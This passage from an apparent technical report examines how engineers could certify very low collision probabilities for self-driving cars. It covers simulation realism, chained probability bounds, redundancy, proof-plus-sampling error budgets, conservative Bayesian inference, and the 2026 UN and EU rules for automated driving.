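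Many simulators get those seconds wrong. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, compared reconstructions of real crashes with crashes from two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene. Real drivers braked increasingly hard as the impact approached, while most of the generated drivers accelerated into the conflict and made little attempt to avoid it. A test with such drivers could make a car look less safe than it is, because a real driver would often have helped to prevent the collision. It could also reward a car for avoiding unrealistic dangers.

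Peng and colleagues' own system, CrashSim, looks up a similar crash in a small library of real ones and uses it to guide a diffusion model. The resulting drivers react and brake much more like those in the reconstructions, and the mix of crash types is closer to national statistics. Part of this improvement follows from the design, because the same kinds of records guide the model. The researchers used CrashSim to create more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, which revealed larger differences between five planners than ordinary driving scenes did. The collection shows which situations a planner handles badly but not how often it would meet them, so it gives no value for δ.

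None of these comparisons shows how people drive around a self-driving car. Yan and colleagues note that drivers may behave differently near one, and that their simulator might need to account for this. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe simulating realistic human behaviour over long periods as an unsolved problem. Simulators for robots that move among pedestrians are also hard to tune, because there is rarely anything like a police crash record to compare them with.

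Simulation can still reduce the amount of real data needed if engineers can measure the first step towards a collision separately. In the swerve example, showing that drivers swerve less than once in a million windows takes about 3 million windows without a swerve, instead of 300 million without a collision. Engineers can then use simulated or staged swerves to measure how often the car fails to avoid a collision. But the total collision rate is correct only if they have thought of every dangerous behaviour. If drivers do something else once in ten million windows, and half of those cases end in a collision, it alone adds 5 × 10⁻⁸, five times the target. Three million windows would probably contain no examples of it.

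## Building a safety certificate from several kinds of evidence

Engineers can establish a probability of 10⁻⁸ without testing for it directly if they can multiply several weaker bounds. For example, bounds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻² multiply to 10⁻⁸, and each looks achievable. But each bound needs its own evidence, and some of that evidence is as hard to collect as evidence for the final figure.

### From violation to accident

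A violation leads to an accident only if two more things happen. The unexpected movement has to create a conflict, meaning that the person and the robot will collide unless one of them brakes or swerves. The attempt to avoid the collision then has to fail. The probability of an accident that begins with a violation is

P(violation) × P(conflict | violation) × P(failed recovery | conflict)

where the vertical bar means "given".

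Cheng and colleagues set a target of 10⁻⁸ for violations, but they based it on crash statistics, so it can reasonably apply to the whole chain of events leading to a crash. If each of the two later steps has a probability of 10⁻², δ can be 10⁻⁴, which a conformal region can support with about 10,000 recorded paths.

The table shows how much evidence the rule of three requires for each factor at 95% confidence. The last column gives the distance a car would have to drive at 100 km/h to collect that evidence, if violations and conflicts happen as often as the limits allow.

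| Step | Limit | Evidence needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation in a 10-second window | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 windows without a violation | 8,300 km |
| Conflict, given a violation | 10⁻² | 300 violations without a conflict | 830,000 km |
| Failed recovery, given a conflict | 10⁻² | 300 conflicts without an accident | 83 million km |

The last step takes 83 million km of driving, the same distance as a direct test for accidents at 10⁻⁸. Conflicts happen in one window out of a million, so collecting 300 takes 300 million windows. Splitting the probability into steps therefore saves no driving unless engineers can get conflicts another way, such as by staging them on a test track or simulating them.

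Staged conflicts have to occur in the same conditions as real ones. Suppose 1% of violations happen on icy roads. Half of these lead to a conflict, and recovery fails in half of those conflicts. On dry roads, 0.5% of violations lead to a conflict, and recovery fails in 1% of those conflicts. Overall, about 1% of violations lead to a conflict. Engineers who test recovery on a dry track will measure a failure rate of 1% and calculate an accident probability of 10⁻⁸. But half of all conflicts happen on ice, so the true probability is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 25 times the target.

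Thumm and colleagues' bound for a robot arm is a chain of this kind. They place failed predictions at random, which could introduce the same error.

The certificate's error probabilities also add up. If each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is up to a 15% chance that at least one of them is. Keeping the total at 5% takes about 37% more data for each bound.

### Two channels that fail together

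Redundancy also works by multiplying probabilities. A camera and a radar that each fail in one window out of 10,000 reach 10⁻⁸ together, but only if their failures are independent. Shared causes can undo most of this benefit. If each channel fails with probability q, and a share s of its failures have a cause that disables both channels, then

P(both fail) = s × q + (1 − s)² × q²

With q = 10⁻⁴ and s = 1%, the first term is 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 10⁻⁸. The pair is therefore about a hundred times as likely to fail as two independent channels. Adding a third channel doesn't help if the same cause disables it too.

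For the total to stay near 10⁻⁸, the two channels can share no more than about one failure in 10,000. To show this by counting, engineers would need about 30,000 failures of one channel during which the other kept working, and collecting them would again take 300 million windows. Engineers can get some of this evidence faster for sensors. They can blind a camera on purpose as often as they like, and they know that a radar works without daylight.

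A planner can use two predictors and avoid both of their tubes, so that a violation occurs only when the person leaves both. Cheng and colleagues doubt that predictors fail independently, although they don't measure how often two fail together. Their motorway test suggests a reason for this doubt. A second predictor would have had the same two seconds of driving as input, so it would probably also have missed a swerve without warning, even if another company had built it from different recordings. If half of the first predictor's violations were also violations for the second, adding the second would reduce δ only from 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

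A second channel that doesn't predict people is more useful. A monitor that brakes whenever the gap to another vehicle falls below a fixed distance can still work when the forecast is wrong. But it uses the same brakes as the first channel, and perhaps the same sensors. If another vehicle swerves in from the next lane, there may also be too little room for either channel to prevent a collision.

### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

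Engineers can also reduce the amount of testing by proving that most situations are safe. If the proof covers everything except a region of probability w, and failures occur there with probability r, then

P(failure) = w × r

With w = 10⁻⁴, a target of 10⁻⁸ requires r to be no more than 10⁻⁴. About 30,000 failure-free samples from inside the region are enough to show this.

Ray and Thakkar combined a logic solver with sampling to measure how often software fails. Their tool tracks two sources of error: the statistical uncertainty in sampled regions, and the total probability of regions neither sampled nor proved safe. At each step, it runs the proof attempt or sample that should most reduce the sum of these errors for the computation it requires. Users can stop it at any time and still get a valid interval, though stopping early makes the interval wider.

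The guarantee requires the probability of every input. The tool also assumes that the input variables are independent, which is untrue of the speeds and distances of cars in traffic.

A proof for a self-driving car has to assume something about other people, such as a limit on how hard the car in front can brake. The region outside the proof contains every window in which somebody breaks an assumption, and w is the probability of such a window. Engineers can estimate part of w from recordings. If a car breaks the braking limit in one window out of 10,000, a million windows will contain about 100 breaches, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. But w also includes breaches that are hard to observe, such as when the sensors miss a car. If the true value of w is 10⁻³, the same 30,000 samples support a bound of only 10⁻⁷. Snow may also raise w sharply.

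Windows from inside the region are also hard to collect, because a car company has to wait for people to break the rules. At w = 10⁻⁴, collecting 30,000 of them takes 300 million windows of ordinary driving, as many as a direct test needs.

A large fleet may already have recorded enough windows in the region. Waymo's driverless cars had driven roughly 3.2 billion windows by the end of June 2026, and about 320,000 of those would lie in a region with w = 10⁻⁴. Engineers would need to replay only these through each new version of the software, though this would have the same limits as any other replay.

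### An error budget for what remains

He and colleagues turn the combination of proof and sampling into a general plan, which they call provable probabilistic safety. They aim to prove that a system's overall failure rate is below a chosen limit. They consider it unrealistic to prove that a complex system never fails, for example that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic. They also reject simulation results alone as proof, because a simulator that differs from the real world can seriously understate the risk.

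In their plan, engineers first prove that as many scenarios as possible are safe. They then simulate scenarios from the remainder and add four quantities:

simulated failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < limit

| Part | Where it comes from | Main ways to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure rate | Failures counted in the simulated runs | Improve the system |
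| Sampling error | Too few runs | More runs, or rare-event simulation |
| System error | The simulated car behaves differently from the real one | Road tests, better models of sensors and steering |
| Environment error | Simulated people and surroundings differ from real ones | Better data and more realistic simulators |

If the sum is below the limit, the true failure rate outside the proved region is too. The budget is useful because a certificate based on it can't leave out the difference between simulated and real people. But for a limit of 10⁻⁸, engineers need to know the effect of that difference to within less than 10⁻⁸.

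Proving more scenarios safe reduces only the sampling error, as the supplementary material by He and colleagues shows. If the scenarios not proven safe have total probability w, one simulated run among them is worth 1/w ordinary runs, or 10,000 when w is 10⁻⁴. The system and environment errors stay the same because scenarios in which the system never fails contributed nothing to them. The proof does limit the real failure rate, since failures can't happen more often than these unproven scenarios do, but when w is 10⁻⁴ this limit is still 10,000 times the target.

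He and colleagues acknowledge that the environment error is hard to calculate. They suggest estimating how much more or less likely each scenario is in reality than in the simulator, and concentrating on the rare, dangerous ones. Such an estimate needs real examples of those scenarios, which are scarce.

They also treat the behaviour of surrounding drivers as almost independent of what the self-driving car does, so they can use ordinary traffic recordings, although drivers may behave differently near a self-driving car. They propose assuming the worst reasonable behaviour for people whom the system affects strongly, which could make the robot overcautious again. A software update can also change the system so much that engineers have to repeat the verification, and He and colleagues know of no effective solution that anyone has put into practice.

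They disagree with researchers who base guarantees on explicit models of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes such an approach for AI systems in general. The approach combines a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The result can be a bound on the probability of harm.

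He and colleagues object that explicit models need assumptions that nobody can state correctly for a complicated environment. Narrow assumptions miss rare cases, and assumptions broad enough to cover them all produce a bound too high to be useful. For instance, one such method counts every state outside a proved safe set as unsafe, although many are harmless. He and colleagues prefer to sample scenarios from a learned model, such as a generative network, so that nobody has to write the assumptions down.

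A learned model still contains assumptions about people, but they are harder to inspect than those in an explicit model. If it assigns a dangerous swerve a tenth of its real probability, the certificate will be wrong, just as it would be if an explicit model ruled the swerve out. Sampling from a learned model probably represents ordinary traffic better. For rare behaviour, explicit assumptions have an advantage because engineers can check them against recordings.

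### Adding what engineers already believe

Before a car goes on the road, engineers usually have some evidence about its safety from simulation, design reviews and the record of similar systems. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a form of conservative Bayesian inference that combines this evidence with road tests.

Ordinary Bayesian inference begins with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When a test produces few or no failures, the prior's shape strongly affects the result, and engineers rarely have good reasons for choosing a particular shape. The conservative method requires only a limited statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than g". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that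 gives the lowest confidence after the test results are included.

For a record without failures, the worst distribution puts the favourable 90% exactly at g. It puts the other 10% just above p, the rate that engineers want to rule out, where a clean record provides the least evidence against it. If q is the prior confidence, the confidence after n clean miles is at least

q e^(−gn) / [ q e^(−gn) + (1 − q) e^(−pn) ]

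Zhao and colleagues applied this to the case that Kalra and Paddock had studied. The rate to rule out is p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the American average for human drivers, and the engineers' goal g is a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence, the odds in favour of the goal begin at 9 to 1. A final confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so clean driving has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. This takes

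n = ln(19/9) / (p − g) = 69 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior evidence, requires 275 million miles. The next table gives the distance for other levels of prior confidence. The 10% and 90% figures come from Zhao and colleagues' paper, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Starting odds | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
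| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | None |

If engineers start out 95% confident, they don't need any road tests, and the certificate consists entirely of their prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. They also recommend simple safety monitors that don't use machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these with established methods.

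A prior belief about how people behave has less support than one about a car, whose design engineers can review. A belief that violations occur less than once in ten billion windows would have to come from recordings too limited to show it, or from an assumption about human behaviour.

If the record includes one death, the requirement under Zhao and colleagues' theorem rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million under Kalra and Paddock's method. The worst distribution now puts the favourable 90% at the lowest failure rate the engineers consider possible, in this example 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so it counts heavily against the favourable case.

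The method can also carry evidence over to a new software version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further tests. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, or roughly five weeks of driving at Waymo's recent pace. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version drove. Even a small doubt about an update therefore adds a lot of test driving, and a company that updates its software every week would never finish the test.

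These calculations assume that one mile is independent of the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts this and wants to show that a fleet has no more than 10⁻⁸ fatal failures per mile. In most of its examples with failures, confidence can eventually approach 100%. Failures can help, probably because a clean record might come from miles so similar that they amount to a single test that the fleet happened to pass. A few failures scattered over a very long record make that less plausible.

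### What regulators accept in late 2026

Under the new international rules, regulators ask manufacturers for a safety case rather than a single probability that combines all this evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The argument typically breaks a general claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in this city", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

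Any of the methods above could support one of those claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference and notes that strong prior confidence could shorten road testing to a feasible length. The person reviewing the case still has to decide whether that confidence is justified.

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted on identical rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a car made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which does not require members to accept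 each other's approvals.

The regulation under the 1958 treaty should take effect in late January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it at the end of July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

Manufacturers will have to run a safety management system, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor the cars after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the car must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Sidley notes that the draft sets no single performance figure. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules depend more on safety management,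 the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs.

Countries can add their own requirements. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more technical detail, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard.

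The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This may be less strict than the UN standard, because the average for manually driven vehicles includes drunk and distracted drivers. The manufacturer must describe its acceptance criteria and how it chose its test scenarios. The scenarios include critical ones, which cover unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability.

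The original EU text also gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but manufacturers may use other measures. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle meets this criterion through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. At 49 km/h, that is roughly 1.5 billion km, more than two and a half times Waymo's driverless total in early December 2026.

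### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

The most direct evidence from developers is a comparison of crash rates, such as Waymo's figures for injury crashes. It measures the whole chain from perception to recovery, so it doesn't require a separate value for δ or for any later step. It also fits the EU definition of unreasonable risk, which compares overall risk with that of manual driving.

The result depends on which human crashes the comparison includes. A company that counts every contact involving its cars should not compare that total with American police records alone, which leave out about half of all crashes.

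Crash rates can support a decision to expand a service, but the first approval has to rely mainly on simulation, track tests and supervised driving. After approval, monitoring can reveal problems that don't show up in the average crash rate, as it did with Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones.

Levy and Perl criticise regulators for not defining acceptable risk in numbers. They found that the EU's AI Act, an American risk management framework and other general rules for AI set no measurable limit and no method for checking one. They prefer aviation's approach, which sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The EU's figure for automated vehicles is closer to aviation's approach, but it is optional and limits deaths rather than errors in predicting people's behaviour.

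None of these vehicle rules requires a manufacturer to prove a numerical bound on how often people will leave the regions its software predicts. A good argument for omitting this is that a car with a poor δ can still be safe if it keeps its distance and brakes well. But before a fleet has driven far enough for a useful crash comparison, reviewers must judge whether the simulated people in a safety case behave realistically in rare situations. The UN's guidance on what evidence to provide was still in draft in 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026).
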